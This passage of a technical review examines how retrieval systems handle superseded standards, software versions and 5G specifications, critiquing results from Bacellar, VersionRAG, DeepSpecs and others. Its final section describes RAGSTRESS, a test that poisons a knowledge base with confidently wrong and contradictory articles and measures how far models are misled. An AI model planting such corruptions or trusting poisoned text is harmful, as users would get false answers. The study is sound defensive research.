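- {D1, D2, D4} passes, even though it skips D3 and includes the 2012 limit.
- {D4} fails, because D2 is also in the frontier.

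The last verdict is odd, since D4 alone contains the limit. It follows from the proof's assumption that the answer depends on the entire frontier. In the experiments on real documents, Bacellar checks only whether the governing document is among the k results. The second verdict matters in practice because a set that passes can still contain an old limit alongside the new one. Bacellar therefore recommends removing superseded documents before the results are passed to the language model.

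Another result concerns subjects with several chains of replacement. Suppose that D5 has a successor too, so that the label "heaters" covers one chain about electrical safety and another about noise. A program that can see only labels and dates has no way to tell which chain the question is about. If there are κ chains that look alike, it picks the right one at most 1/κ of the time. With R as the probability that the search finds a suitable starting document, this gives

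$$\text{TCA}\le \frac{R}{\kappa}$$

With R = 0.9 and two chains, TCA can't exceed 0.45.

This result needs two corrections. Bacellar defines κ as the number of documents on the subject divided by the number in the closure, but uses it in the proof as the number of chains. If a subject has ten documents, two in one chain and eight in the other, and the search starts at the beginning of the shorter chain, the definition gives κ = 5 and a ceiling of 20%. Yet a program that picks a chain at random will be right half the time. Bacellar also assumes that the program returns documents from only one chain. With two chains of two documents each and five places in the results, it could return all four documents.

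The chain ceiling is a worst case, because real chains usually differ in ways a program can use. Two of Bacellar's other theorems also rest on worst cases. One proves that collections can exist in which ordinary search always finds the best match while TCA is arbitrarily close to zero. The other proves that a system that succeeds on every possible collection must look up documents by subject or date as well as by similarity. Experiments are needed to find out how common these worst cases are.

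All the results assume that the collection stays fixed during the search, that the program can work out the question's subject, and that there is a single replacement relation with every link known and certain. Standards often violate the last assumption. Extracted links can be wrong, as Shah and colleagues found with their solar rules, and different authorities may recognise different replacements. Also, if a record listed an amendment as a replacement for the whole standard, the frontier would contain the amendment and lose the standard it amends. Recording replacements clause by clause would avoid this.

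### Two-stage search on three collections

Bacellar's remedy uses the outdated document as a stepping stone:

1. An ordinary search finds documents that match the question, such as the lodash vulnerability notice.
2. The program reads the subject label of each match, such as its vulnerability number, and looks up later documents with the same label in an index.
3. It puts those later documents at the top of the results.

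Bacellar tested this on three sets of real document pairs. In each pair, the later document overrides the older one. The table gives the share of questions for which the later document was among the first five results. The keyword search uses BM25, a standard formula that gives rare words more weight.

| Collection | Pairs | Documents searched | Keyword search | Embedding search | Two-stage search |
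|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability notices and release notes | 159 | 2,318 | 0.138 | 0.270 | 0.975 |
| US Supreme Court opinions | 122 | 244 | 0.893 | 0.172 | 0.926 |
| Drug labels and recall notices | 500 | 3,000 | 0.004 | 0.064 | 0.774 |

For the software collection, a language model used the vulnerability notice in each pair to write one question, without using the vulnerability number. Bacellar added 2,000 artificial notices as distractors. Embedding search usually found the right notice but missed the release note. In a separate comparison, all seven embedding models placed the notice in the top five for at least 95% of questions, but none found the release note for more than 28.3%. In one model family, the larger models did worse. All seven are small, with at most 335 million parameters, so newer models may do better.

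Two common improvements didn't help. Having a language model write an imaginary release note and searching for similar texts scored 0.151. Using a second model to re-sort the top results of both searches scored 0.233, but re-sorting can't recover a document that neither search found. Bacellar showed the same limit with 1,000 synthetic questions on whether employees may trade particular shares. One system had the true replacement links but could only reorder the top 20 results, and it scored zero on questions that involved a single replacement.

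The two-stage score of 0.975 equals the rate at which keyword search found the vulnerability notice, because the index then supplied the right release note every time. None of the 159 release notes contains the number of the vulnerability it fixes, so the link must come from GitHub's advisory database, which maps each vulnerability to a release. Embedding search didn't have that information, so the comparison reflects the value of a good amendment record more than the quality of the search methods.

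In the court collection, plain keyword search was nearly as good as two-stage search, and the difference is within the margin of error. A court that overrules a case cites it by name. Keyword search found the overruling opinion more often than the overruled one, 89.3% of the time compared with 83.6%. This contradicts Bacellar's claim that no search can beat the success rate of its first stage. The proof assumes that the governing document has almost no similarity to the question, which isn't true of an opinion that names the case being asked about.

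Standards may be closer to the court cases than to the release notes, since a new RFC lists the numbers of the RFCs it makes obsolete. But that list is in only one chunk of the new document, and the chunk with the new limit may not mention the old document.

### Why errors remain

Most remaining errors start in the first stage. Three of the four software questions that failed were too vague to identify a package, such as one asking whether "the issue with improper validation" had been fixed. The fourth concerned an obscure package whose notice shared no useful words with the question.

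The drug questions described a condition without naming the drug. Many drugs treat high blood pressure, so keyword search often found the wrong label, and the index then supplied the wrong recall notice. Keyword search found the right label 77.4% of the time. Bacellar calls this figure a ceiling set by the collection, but questions that named the drug would probably raise it. In a synthetic test on court rulings, adding the parties' surnames to the question raised the first stage's success rate from 31.2% to 100%. The drug test also has an odd premise, because a recall notice doesn't replace a label the way a new edition replaces an old one. A company can recall contaminated lots of a drug that remains approved.

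Errors in the second stage arise when a label covers more than one matter. Bacellar added misleading documents about the same employees and shares to the trading test. On the hardest questions, where the latest document came from a different source, the score was then 0.652, rising to 0.776 when the program also applied ten rules on which kinds of document cancel which. For standards, a label such as "IEC 60335" would cause similar confusion because it covers a series with many parts, so a label that includes the part number would be safer.

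Bacellar also measured how the search affects the answer. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, received the top five documents and had to say whether the vulnerability had a patch. All 159 vulnerabilities had one. With embedding search, the model wrongly answered "not patched" 39.0% of the time, almost always when the release note was missing from the results. With two-stage search, the rate fell to 16.4%. The release note was then missing for only 2.5% of the questions, so for at least 13.9% the model answered wrongly even though it had received the release note. The release notes don't give the vulnerability's number, so the model may not have connected them to the vulnerability.

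### A bonus for recent documents

Many developers try a simpler fix, which is to give newer documents a higher score. Grofsky (2025), in *Freshness and the Limits of Heuristic Trend Detection in Temporal RAG*, uses a typical formula:

$$\text{score}=\alpha\cos(q,d)+(1-\alpha)\cdot 0.5^{\,\text{age}/h}$$

Here α is the weight given to similarity, and h is the half-life, the time it takes the bonus to halve. The defaults are α = 0.7 and h = 14 days. Grofsky designed them for security logs, and they don't help with standards. After a year the bonus is below a ten-millionth, so a one-year-old edition gains practically nothing over a ten-year-old one.

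A half-life of two years is more sensible. The table applies it, with α = 0.7, to another invented set of documents.

| Document | Similarity | Age | Bonus term | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 edition, superseded | 0.90 | 6 years | 0.125 | 0.668 |
| 2024 edition, in force | 0.86 | 2 years | 0.5 | 0.752 |
| Draft of the next edition | 0.84 | new | 1 | 0.888 |
| Amendment that changes only the labelling clause | 0.70 | new | 1 | 0.790 |
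| Article on a different product | 0.66 | new | 1 | 0.762 |

The bonus lifts the edition in force above the superseded one. But it lifts the draft, the amendment and the article even higher, so the edition in force drops from second place to fourth. With k = 3, the language model wouldn't receive it.

No value of α ranks the edition in force first, because it outranks the superseded edition only if α is below about 0.904 and outranks the draft only if α is above about 0.962. No other half-life works for these documents either. The formula also penalizes old standards that are still in force.

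Recency helps most when every document states one value of one fact and the newest is always right, as in Murshed's test. A recency bonus raised the share of questions for which the current version ranked first from 46.4% to 78.4%. Taking the two most similar statements and putting the newer one first raised it to 92.5%. But most of the facts had only two versions. For facts with three or more, the second method got 53.3%, because the two candidates often did not include the current version. When Murshed scrambled the dates, the second method fell to 48.4%, roughly the level of plain search.

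A better ranking didn't always produce better answers. Qwen2.5-14B, one of two language models that Murshed tested, answered 55.8% of the questions correctly with the results in their original order and only 32.9% after they were reordered. The reordered results still included the outdated statement, and the model saw no dates. With the year shown beside each statement, it answered about 96% correctly with either order.

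*Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) found a smaller benefit in medicine and law. Each question came with one current document and two outdated ones. When the dates were accurate, ranking by both relevance and recency reduced errors from outdated documents by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points. Without dates the benefit was small, and wrong dates could favour an outdated document.

In Grofsky's test on 4,500 vulnerability records, plain embedding search never ranked the newest relevant record in the top ten. The formula did so for two of five questions with α = 0.7 and for three with α = 0.3, but the share of relevant records in the top ten fell from 84% with plain search to 76% and then 68%. One of the newest records rose only from 2,173rd place to 104th, so even a strong bonus may not bring a document into the top ten if its wording is far from the question's.

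Sorting by date alone is worse. *When Old Facts Return* (Yadav, 2026) re-sorted retrieved statements by arrival time in a test of 130 software changes. Outdated answers almost disappeared, but accuracy fell from 61.5% to 50.8%, and the language model attempted only 72 of the 130 questions. Newer statements about other settings had probably displaced the relevant ones.

Yadav then added each old statement again, as if someone had reopened an old file. Accuracy with date sorting dropped to 6.9%. The accuracy of Yadav's own memory system, which also treats the latest arrival as current, fell from 98.5% to 10.8%. A rule against reviving replaced values raised the system's accuracy to 97.7%, but would also reject a genuine return to an earlier value.

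Even when documents are dated correctly, the newest one may not apply yet. For example, the US documents that set each year's tax amounts come out the previous autumn (*Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*).

Language models that re-sort search results may favor newer passages without being asked to. *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?* (2025) tested this by adding invented dates to 100 ranked passages without changing their content. The lowest-ranked passage was dated 1 January 2025, and each passage above it was dated one year earlier, with the top one dated 1926. According to Prior and colleagues, the models systematically moved passages with newer dates up the ranking.

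The right strength for a recency bonus also depends on the subject. *Chronofy* (2026) found that the best decay rate ranged from 0 for stable medical diagnoses to 10 for political events. A knowledge base of standards can include a definition that hasn't changed in decades and a limit that changed last month, sometimes in the same document.

Scoring a document by whether it was valid on the date in the question makes more sense, but adding a recency bonus can make valid documents score lower than expired ones. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives an expired document a fixed time score of 0.05, while a valid document's score starts at 1 and halves every 30 days by default. After about 130 days, a standard that is still in force has a lower time score than an expired one.

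Validity dates also have to be accurate. *TimelyRAG* (Nam, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested search on artificial regulations with many near-identical versions. Plain keyword search scored 0.209 on a ranking measure that runs from 0 to 1. Removing documents whose effective period didn't match the question lowered the score to 0.168, but the same kind of filter using the benchmark's correct dates raised it to 0.332. The paper's own method keeps every document but penalizes each one according to how far its effective period is from the date in the question. This method scored 0.282, so a gradual penalty may be safer than a strict filter when a program has to extract the dates.

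## Retrieval that tracks versions and changes

A date filter keeps expired text out of an answer, but some questions are about expired text or the versions themselves. An engineer might ask what the 2018 edition of a standard requires, which editions the company holds, or what changed between 2018 and 2025. *VersionRAG* (Huwiler, Stockinger and Fürst, 2025) describes a system that treats these as separate tasks and uses a different search for each.

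### Questions about content, editions and changes

The examples come from software documentation, which has numbered versions much as standards have editions. One question is how stable the function assert.CallTracker is in version 15.14.0 of Node.js, a program for running JavaScript. The manuals for neighbouring versions describe the function in nearly the same words, but version 16.20.2 marks it as deprecated, meaning developers should stop using it. For a content question like this, the retrieval program has to restrict the search to one version before it ranks chunks by similarity.

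Similarity search is a poor way to list versions. The test collection has six files for Bootstrap, a toolkit for building websites, but plain RAG returns only five chunks, so it will miss at least one version unless a chunk mentions several. The program should look up the versions in a catalogue instead.

Changes are harder to retrieve, because a removal leaves no text for a search to match. If a user asks when Node.js removed the function assert.deepEqual(), a search will find old warnings that the function is deprecated, but not the manual that no longer contains it. The program has to compare the versions in advance and index the differences.

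### How VersionRAG works

VersionRAG stores its knowledge base as a graph, a set of nodes joined by links. The graph has five levels.

| Level | What each node represents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Category | A group of related documents | Node.js documentation |
| Document | A document in all its versions | Manual for the Assert module |
| Version | One version, linked to the next | 22.14.0 |
| Content | A chunk of that version | A paragraph on one function |
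| Change | A difference between versions | A new function |

Indexing takes five steps:

1. A language model reads the first pages of each file and extracts the title, the version and the type of document.
2. The model groups files that are versions of the same document and sorts the documents into categories.
3. The program creates the nodes and links the versions in order.
4. It cuts the text into chunks, embeds them and labels each one with its version.
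5. It records the changes. If a file is a changelog, the model extracts the changes listed there. Otherwise a comparison program finds the lines that differ between consecutive versions, and the model describes each difference in words.

The descriptions from the last step make even a removal searchable, since the index now contains a sentence about it.

A language model classifies each question and extracts any document name and version number. Questions about which versions exist go to the version nodes, and questions about changes go to the change nodes. Content questions go to an ordinary embedding search, limited to one version if the question calls for it.

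### Results on 100 questions

Huwiler and colleagues wrote 100 questions about 34 files totaling about 710 pages and called the set VersionQA. They compared VersionRAG with plain RAG and with GraphRAG, which uses a language model to extract entities and relationships from the text but doesn't link one version to the next. All three used DeepSeek-R1 70B, an open model from early 2025. GPT-4.1 graded the answers, and the researchers reviewed the grading by hand.

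| Type of question | Questions | Plain RAG | GraphRAG | VersionRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple content | 20 | 95% | 85% | 100% |
| Complex content | 20 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Content of a particular version | 20 | 55% | 45% | 100% |
| Which versions exist | 20 | 35% | 80% | 100% |
| Changes listed in a changelog | 10 | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| Undocumented changes | 10 | 0% | 10% | 60% |
| All | 100 | 58% | 64% | 90% |

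The 45% for GraphRAG is a correction. The paper's detailed breakdown gives 100%, but GraphRAG's overall score would then be 75% and not 64%.

Only 60 of the 100 questions depend on the version, although the abstract describes 58% and 64% as accuracy on version-sensitive questions. On those 60, plain RAG got 38% right, GraphRAG 52% and VersionRAG 90%, so tracking versions helped more than the overall figures suggest. Across all 100 questions, VersionRAG got 32 more right than plain RAG, but 13 of those came from questions about which versions exist. Some of these only ask whether the system holds a given version, which a simple list of files could answer.

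The 60% on undocumented changes is based on only ten questions. In one, the user asks when Node.js added the function partialDeepStrictEqual, and the expected answer is version 22.14.0. But the collection has no versions between 21.7.3 and 22.14.0, so comparing them shows only that the function was added after 21.7.3 and no later than 22.14.0. A company that skipped an edition of a standard has the same gap in its knowledge base, and its assistant should give a range instead of naming the first edition it holds that contains the change.

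Of VersionRAG's ten wrong answers, eight came from misclassified questions and two from changes that the program had missed during indexing.

Indexing the collection took 25 minutes and cost $0.17, compared with more than five hours and $6.67 for GraphRAG. Huwiler and colleagues report that it used 97% fewer input and output tokens combined, and 94% fewer input tokens. Tokens are the word fragments that language models process and providers charge for. Plain RAG is cheaper still because it needs no language model for indexing.

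VersionRAG did worse with smaller models, scoring 79% with GPT-4o mini and 55% with Llama 3 8B. Plain RAG scored 47% with Llama. The version filter didn't help Llama on questions about a particular version, where both systems scored 40%. On changelog questions, VersionRAG with Llama scored 30%, below plain RAG's 50%. Llama misclassified 24% of the questions, while DeepSeek misclassified 8%. Llama's index also had 42% fewer nodes for changes between versions than DeepSeek's. Using DeepSeek only for indexing raised the score from 55% to 68%, and using it only for retrieval and answering raised it to 74%. All three models are old, and current ones would probably misclassify fewer questions.

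It is less clear how well the design would suit standards. Every file in the test is a complete document. If VersionRAG treated a two-page amendment to a standard as the next version, its comparison would report nearly the whole standard as removed. The graph also puts versions in a single sequence, which doesn't fit 3GPP's parallel Releases or some RFCs. For example, RFC 8210 describes version 1 of a protocol for routers but, as Shah and colleagues point out, it only updates RFC 6810, so the older document is still in force.

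VersionRAG also can't convert a calendar date into a version number. Huwiler and colleagues give the example of a user asking which features appeared in the third quarter of 2023. Questions about standards often depend on a date, such as the day someone installed a boiler.

### Clauses, changes and reasons in DeepSpecs

*DeepSpecs* (Manvattira, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant for 5G specifications that can also explain why a requirement changed. The assistant has three databases.

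| Database | What each entry contains | What it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| SpecDB | One clause of one version, with its specification number, clause number, version and date | What the clause requires |
| ChangeDB | The lines that differ between adjacent versions of a clause | When it changed |
| TDocDB | One change from an approved Change Request, with the reason and the consequences of not approving it | Why it changed |

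The first two cover 2,137 specifications from Releases 17 and 18, and TDocDB covers 997 Change Requests. 3GPP deliberately leaves reasons out of the specifications, so searching the specifications alone will not reliably find those reasons.

To answer a "why" question, DeepSpecs first checks whether the user named a specification. If not, it searches ChangeDB for the most relevant change and takes the specification number from that change. It then keeps only the Change Requests for that specification and ranks them by similarity to the question.

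ChangeDB treats the earliest version of a clause in the collection as the one in which 3GPP introduced it. If only Releases 17 and 18 were loaded, a clause introduced in Release 15 would look new in Release 17.

DeepSpecs also follows references between clauses. For example, a clause in specification TS 38.211 may define a feature but leave the conditions for using it to TS 38.214. The procedure is as follows:

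1. A language model writes an imaginary answer to the question, and the program searches SpecDB for similar clauses. This helps because engineers' questions are often too short to match well.
2. Fixed text patterns pick out references in those clauses, such as "clause 5.1.6.4 of TS 38.214".
3. The program looks up each cited clause by its specification number and clause number.
4. It does the same for references inside the cited clauses. In the experiments it stopped after two levels.
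5. It ranks all the cited clauses by similarity to the question and keeps the best few.

The program follows references because similarity search misses the cited clauses. It still ranks these clauses by similarity at the end, but they have their own places in the final set, so they compete only with each other.

### Tests on 5G questions

Manvattira and colleagues tested DeepSpecs on two sets of questions. The first has 573 questions from practice, 102 from an engineers' forum and 471 based on a teaching website, all reviewed by three volunteers with advanced backgrounds in mobile networks. A language model was given an expert answer and chose the better of two candidate answers. Its choices matched those of human experts on 92.4% of 144 pairs. The table shows how often each system's answer beat one from GPT-4o without retrieval. Chat3GPP is an earlier RAG assistant for the same specifications.

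| Model that wrote the answer | No retrieval | Chat3GPP | DeepSpecs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 48.6% | 56.6% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 62.5% | 68.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50.8% | 74.4% | 79.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 87.2% | 93.7% | 95.4% |

DeepSpecs beat Chat3GPP with all eight models tested, by 1.7 to 5.6 percentage points. The margin is modest, but many of these questions probably don't depend on references or past changes. A high win rate doesn't mean the answers were complete. GPT-4.1 with DeepSpecs won 95.4% of its comparisons, but when a model graded its answers against a list of required points, it averaged only 3.29 out of 5, compared with 2.67 without retrieval.

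The second set has 350 questions about why 3GPP made particular changes. A language model wrote them from approved Change Requests, and people checked them. With GPT-4o, DeepSpecs won 77.0% of comparisons and Chat3GPP won 59.3%, even though the researchers switched off reference-following in DeepSpecs. This comparison favours DeepSpecs because the answers come from the kind of document stored in TDocDB. Like Bacellar's test with the advisory database, it mainly shows that access to the right records helps.

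A separate test measured only how well the systems followed references. The researchers took 903 references from ten Release 18 specifications and kept those that helped explain the clause citing them. DeepSpecs retrieved 71% of the helpful clauses and Chat3GPP retrieved 23%. But only 19% of what DeepSpecs retrieved was helpful, so the language model had to ignore a lot of irrelevant text.

Neither test shows how much each part contributed to the results on the 573 practical questions. To measure that, the researchers would have had to run the same questions with one part switched off at a time.

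### Taking the Release from the question

*TelcoAI* (Ghosh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes another assistant for 3GPP specifications. A language model extracts any Release, series and specification numbers from the question. If the user asks how the architecture in specification 23.558 changed between R17 and R18, the model extracts Releases 17 and 18, series 23 and specification 23.558. The assistant retrieves the 40 best matches, discards those whose labels don't match those numbers, and gives the top five of the rest to the model that writes the answer.

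TelcoAI applies the filter after the search, which is risky when versions are nearly identical. The test questions cover Releases 16 to 19. If a clause has almost the same wording in all four, the 40 results may contain only about ten different clauses, and a filter for one Release would discard about 30 of the results. In a larger collection, other versions could take all 40 places and leave nothing after filtering. VersionRAG avoids this by filtering before the search.

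Ghosh and colleagues added the parts of their system one by one and tested each stage on 41 expert questions. They measured recall, the share of the points in the expert's answer that also appeared in the assistant's. The filter raised recall from 0.79 to 0.82, a difference that could easily be chance with so few questions. The full system, which also uses diagrams, reached 0.87, compared with 0.75 for Chat3GPP. Only about six of the questions compare versions, and Ghosh and colleagues leave better comparison across versions to future work. Even after the system retrieves the right chunks from both Releases, the model still has to identify what differs.

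### Validity dates and replacement links

A Release number in the question makes filtering fairly easy, but users often give a date or nothing at all. The system in *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* stores extra information with each embedding: when the text became valid, when it stopped being valid, which chunk it replaced and which chunk replaced it. It archives old chunks instead of deleting them. Its ranking formula has four parts:

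$$\text{score}=0.35\,s+0.25\,t+0.25\,c+0.15\,r$$

Here, s is similarity to the question, t is the time score and c is confidence in the source. The last term, r, is a bonus for chunks with many links to others. It can't exceed 0.3, so links add at most 0.045 to the score. The formula only counts links, whereas Bacellar's two-stage search in effect follows a replacement link from an old chunk to its successor.

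The paper tests this on about 140 questions about artificial company policies, most with four versions.

| Method | All questions | Questions about a past date |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity only | 31.2% | 1.7% |
| Similarity and time score | 66.7% | 71.7% |
| All four parts | 61.7% | 70.0% |

The simpler formula beat the full one, so the dates accounted for nearly all of the benefit. Removing the link bonus made no difference, though the test data had only 11 dependency links. Removing the confidence term improved the result. That term would cause trouble with standards, because confidence halves every 30 days unless users keep approving the text. A technical document's confidence starts at 0.85 and falls to 0.11 after 90 days, when the system classes the document as dormant and ranks it lower.

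*MRAG* (2024) takes a related approach without changing how documents are stored. It splits a question into its subject and its time constraint, then scores passages on each separately. Nam and colleagues judge validity for each clause rather than for whole documents, and their gradual date penalty did better than a strict filter.

A filter also has to test whether a text was in force on a given date, not whether it carries that date. In an example from *JFinBench* (2026), a test based on Japanese finance exams, an AI agent asked Japan's official law service for the rules as of 1 April 2026. The results included one text dated 31 March 2026 and another dated 1 April 2024. A filter for documents from 2026 would have discarded the older text, although it was the right one.

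### One question through a version filter

For a question about date D, a chunk should pass the filter if

$$\text{start}\le D<\text{end}$$

where a text that nothing has replaced has no end date. The following invented knowledge base has two editions of a heater standard, H, and two of a standard for measuring methods, M. The similarity column refers to a question about how much current a portable heater may leak.

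| Chunk | Content | Start | End | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H:2018, clause 8 | Limit of 0.9 mA, measured according to M:2015, clause 5 | 1 January 2019 | 1 July 2026 | 0.91 |
| H:2025, clause 8 | Limit of 0.6 mA, measured according to M | 1 July 2026 | – | 0.88 |
| M:2015, clause 5 | Measure leakage after 10 minutes | 1 January 2016 | 1 September 2026 | 0.62 |
| M:2026, clause 5 | Calibrate the meter every year | 1 September 2026 | – | 0.30 |
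| M:2026, clause 7 | Measure leakage after 30 minutes | 1 September 2026 | – | 0.60 |

Suppose an engineer asks on 5 December 2026 for the limit in H:2018. The program extracts the standard and the edition, and only one chunk passes the filter. The assistant correctly answers 0.9 mA and should add that H:2025 replaced this edition on 1 July.

If the engineer asks how much current a heater may leak without stating an edition, a filter that works only from stated editions does nothing. With k = 1, the search returns H:2018 because 0.91 is higher than 0.88, and the assistant gives the old limit. If the program instead assumes today's date, it excludes H:2018 because 5 December is after that edition's end date, and the assistant answers 0.6 mA.

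That is the right answer for a heater going on sale now. But the engineer may be investigating a heater sold in May 2026, when the limit was 0.9 mA. Filtering can't resolve this because the question doesn't give the sale date, so the assistant should either ask for it or state which edition and date it assumed.

### When the metadata are wrong

A filter trusts its labels completely, so a small error made during ingestion can hide the right text. These are some ways it could happen with the heater standard:

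| Error in the metadata | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| H:2018 has no end date | The current limit | Both editions pass, and the old one ranks first |
| The program switched editions on the publication date, 1 December 2025 | The limit in March 2026 | Only H:2025 passes, so the answer is 0.6 mA instead of 0.9 mA |
| H:2025 carries the label "2018" | The limit in H:2025 | No chunk passes |

A system that reads the edition from the first pages, as VersionRAG does, can easily assign the wrong label in the last row, because a standard's opening pages often name the edition it replaces. An empty result is noticeable, but it becomes dangerous if the program then repeats the search without a filter and doesn't tell the user. The other two errors are harder to detect because the answer comes with a genuine quotation and a plausible date.

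A document's dates may be correct for the document but wrong for a passage in it. In South Korea, each amending law or decree ends with addenda that set out when and to whom the changes apply, and the official merged text keeps all the old addenda at the end. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* describes a decree on small and medium-sized companies that still includes an addendum from 2014, long after its effect ended. A filter based on the document's dates would correctly accept the current decree but let the expired addendum through with it. The paper calls finding out when an addendum stops applying "a legal question, not a lookup", and somebody has to read the addendum to answer it.

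### When a cited standard has a new edition

References complicate the choice further, because the cited text may have to be retrieved for a different date from the text that cites it. In the example, H:2018 has a dated reference to M:2015, clause 5, so an engineer checking a heater against H:2018 has to measure after 10 minutes. But M:2015 ended on 1 September 2026, so a filter set to today's date would remove it. A program that follows a dated reference has to retrieve the cited edition even if it is no longer in force.

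H:2025 refers to M without a date, so the reference now means M:2026. In that edition, the measuring method has moved from clause 5 to clause 7, and clause 5 contains the rule on calibrating the meter. A program that assumed the method was still in clause 5 would retrieve the calibration rule, so it should search the new edition for the method instead.

This undated reference also causes a change that an assistant would miss if it compared only the heater standards. In July and August 2026, H:2025 referred to M:2015, which specifies a measurement after 10 minutes. Since September it has referred to M:2026, which specifies a measurement after 30 minutes, although nobody has edited H:2025. To report what changed for heater manufacturers in 2026, an assistant would have to compare the cited standards as well.

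DeepSpecs could make a similar mistake with Releases. In 3GPP specifications, an undated reference to another 3GPP document usually means the latest version in the same Release. Manvattira and colleagues describe a lookup that matches the specification and clause numbers but not the Release. With Releases 17 and 18 both in SpecDB, the lookup could therefore follow a reference in a Release 17 clause to Release 18 text. SpecDB already stores the version of every clause, so adding the Release to the lookup should be easy. The reference test used only Release 18 specifications, so it doesn't measure how often this happens.

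Operators can also look for affected clauses as soon as a cited standard changes. In *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings*, when a new chunk replaces an old one, the program flags every chunk that depends on the old one for review and lowers its confidence by 0.15, or by 0.075 for chunks one step further away. The flag would be useful for standards, but the automatic penalty would be wrong for dated references, because H:2018 still refers to M:2015 even after newer editions of M are published.

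A working reference can still lead to an outdated standard. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) cited IEEE 1012-2016, a standard on checking systems and software, after the 2024 edition had replaced it. Reviewers later confirmed the reference's DOI, a permanent identifier for a publication, without noticing the problem. The DOI correctly leads to the 2016 edition and will continue to do so, so they would have needed to look up whether a newer edition had replaced it.

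## How language models answer from outdated or contradictory passages

Retrieval programs sometimes mistakenly pass superseded text to the language model that writes the answer. The retrieved passages may disagree with each other or with what the model learned in training, and the model then has to select which information to use. Researchers call both kinds of disagreement knowledge conflicts.

A language model computes each word of its answer from the question, the retrieved passages and its weights (the numbers set during training). The software has no rule for choosing between conflicting claims, so how much the passages influence the answer depends on how the developer trained the model.

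What a model learned in training is little help when a standard has just changed, because a model trained before the new edition came out can only have learned the old one. *Stale-Document Poisoning* measured this for medical guidance by testing twelve models without retrieval. The models answered 88% to 100% of the questions correctly when the guidance had changed years earlier, but only 61% to 90% when it had changed recently. The questions about recent changes may also have been harder. If a standard is behind a paywall, a model may not have learned any edition of it.

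### Five possible answers

In the invented heater example, the limit fell from 0.9 mA to 0.6 mA on 1 July 2026, when H:2025 replaced H:2018, and the measuring time rose from 10 to 30 minutes on 1 September. Suppose an engineer asks on 5 December 2026 what the limit is and how to measure it, and the model receives chunks from every edition.

| What the model does | Example of an answer |
|---|---|
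| Follows the old text | 0.9 mA, measured after 10 minutes |
| Follows the new text | 0.6 mA, measured after 30 minutes |
| Blends the two | 0.6 mA, measured after 10 minutes |
| Reports both | 0.9 mA until 30 June 2026 and 0.6 mA since then, with the measuring method for each period |
| Abstains | The passages give different limits, and it is unclear which one applies |

Either of the first two answers can be right, depending on when the heater was sold. An answer that blends the two is the hardest error to notice because each half comes from a real source, and the whole answer was correct in July and August. Reporting both answers matters most when standards bodies disagree about what applies.

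Few tests can distinguish all five. A multiple-choice test records only whether the model picked the right option, and tests with free-text answers tend not to count blends separately.

### A test with deliberately corrupted documents

Yang, Ma and Du (2026), in *RAGSTRESS*, measured how five models cope when the knowledge base itself is wrong. They started with 14,042 multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects from MMLU, a widely used exam-style benchmark. A language model turned each question into a short reference article that states the correct answer, and then wrote twelve corrupted versions of the article. These cover four kinds of error at three levels of severity:

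- **Factual corruption:** the article gives a wrong option as the correct answer, in the same confident tone.
- **Contradiction:** an added statement asserts a different answer, so the article supports two answers at once.
- **Numeric typo:** a number in the correct answer gains or loses a digit, or two digits swap places. For example, 100 becomes 1000.
- **Relevance poisoning:** two or three off-topic sentences follow the original text.

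All 182,546 articles went into one index. Each model answered the same 700 questions under 15 conditions, giving 52,500 answers in total. One condition had no retrieval, one allowed only clean articles, and one searched the whole mixed collection. Each of the other twelve allowed only one kind of error at one level of severity. A filter controlled which articles the search could return, while the search method, the prompt and the number of chunks (five) stayed the same. The prompt contained no warning about errors.

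The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the three severity levels where these apply.

| Condition | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek R1 | Qwen3-32B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 86.7 | 78.6 | 77.1 | 83.1 | 42.3 |
| Clean articles | 99.4 | 99.7 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 98.6 |
| Factual corruption | 52.2 | 74.7 | 50.4 | 29.9 | 27.2 |
| Contradiction | 51.0 | 89.2 | 65.0 | 42.1 | 31.7 |
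| Numeric typo | 92.2 | 96.2 | 95.2 | 92.5 | 88.6 |
| Relevance poisoning | 98.2 | 99.3 | 98.9 | 99.0 | 94.0 |
| Mixed collection | 82.4 | 95.0 | 91.3 | 81.6 | 74.7 |

With clean articles, every model scored between 98.6% and 100%. The articles state the answers outright, so the models mostly needed only to copy them.

Under factual corruption, every article the search could return gave a wrong answer, so a model could be right only by using what it had learned in training. Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, scored 74.7%. This was 25 points below its score with clean articles but only 4 points below its score without retrieval, so it mostly answered as it did without retrieval. Qwen3-32B, from 2025, scored higher than Opus without retrieval, at 83.1%, but fell to 29.9% with the corrupted articles, so its answer must have gone from right to wrong on at least 53% of the questions.

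How well models answered without retrieval didn't predict their robustness, because a model that can produce the correct answer may still abandon it when a fluent document contradicts it. The tendency to keep the correct answer comes from training. Yang and colleagues cite earlier work in which training models to follow instructions changed how much they relied on the text in the prompt.

Five models are too few to establish a general rule. An older Claude model wrote the false articles, which may have biased how the two Claude models handled them. But Sonnet 4 fell to 52.2%, so being a Claude model can't by itself explain Opus's result.

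Severity had little effect on factual corruption, where each model's scores differed by at most 3 points between levels. For contradictions, four of the five models scored lowest at the middle level. Sonnet 4 scored 41.1% at that level and about 56% at the mild and severe levels. A language model assigned the levels and nobody checked them, so the pattern may come from how that model wrote the articles.

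The mixed collection did far less harm, even though corrupted articles outnumbered clean ones by 12 to 1 and made up about 79% of the retrieved chunks. Yang and colleagues explain that models partly recover when correct evidence is also available. The mix of versions probably helped too, because only three of the 13 versions of each article replace the right answer and three more contain both answers. The other seven still mark the right option, so a model that followed the majority would usually be right. In a knowledge base with four old editions of a standard and one new one, following the majority would give the wrong answer.

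### How closely the false articles resemble old standards

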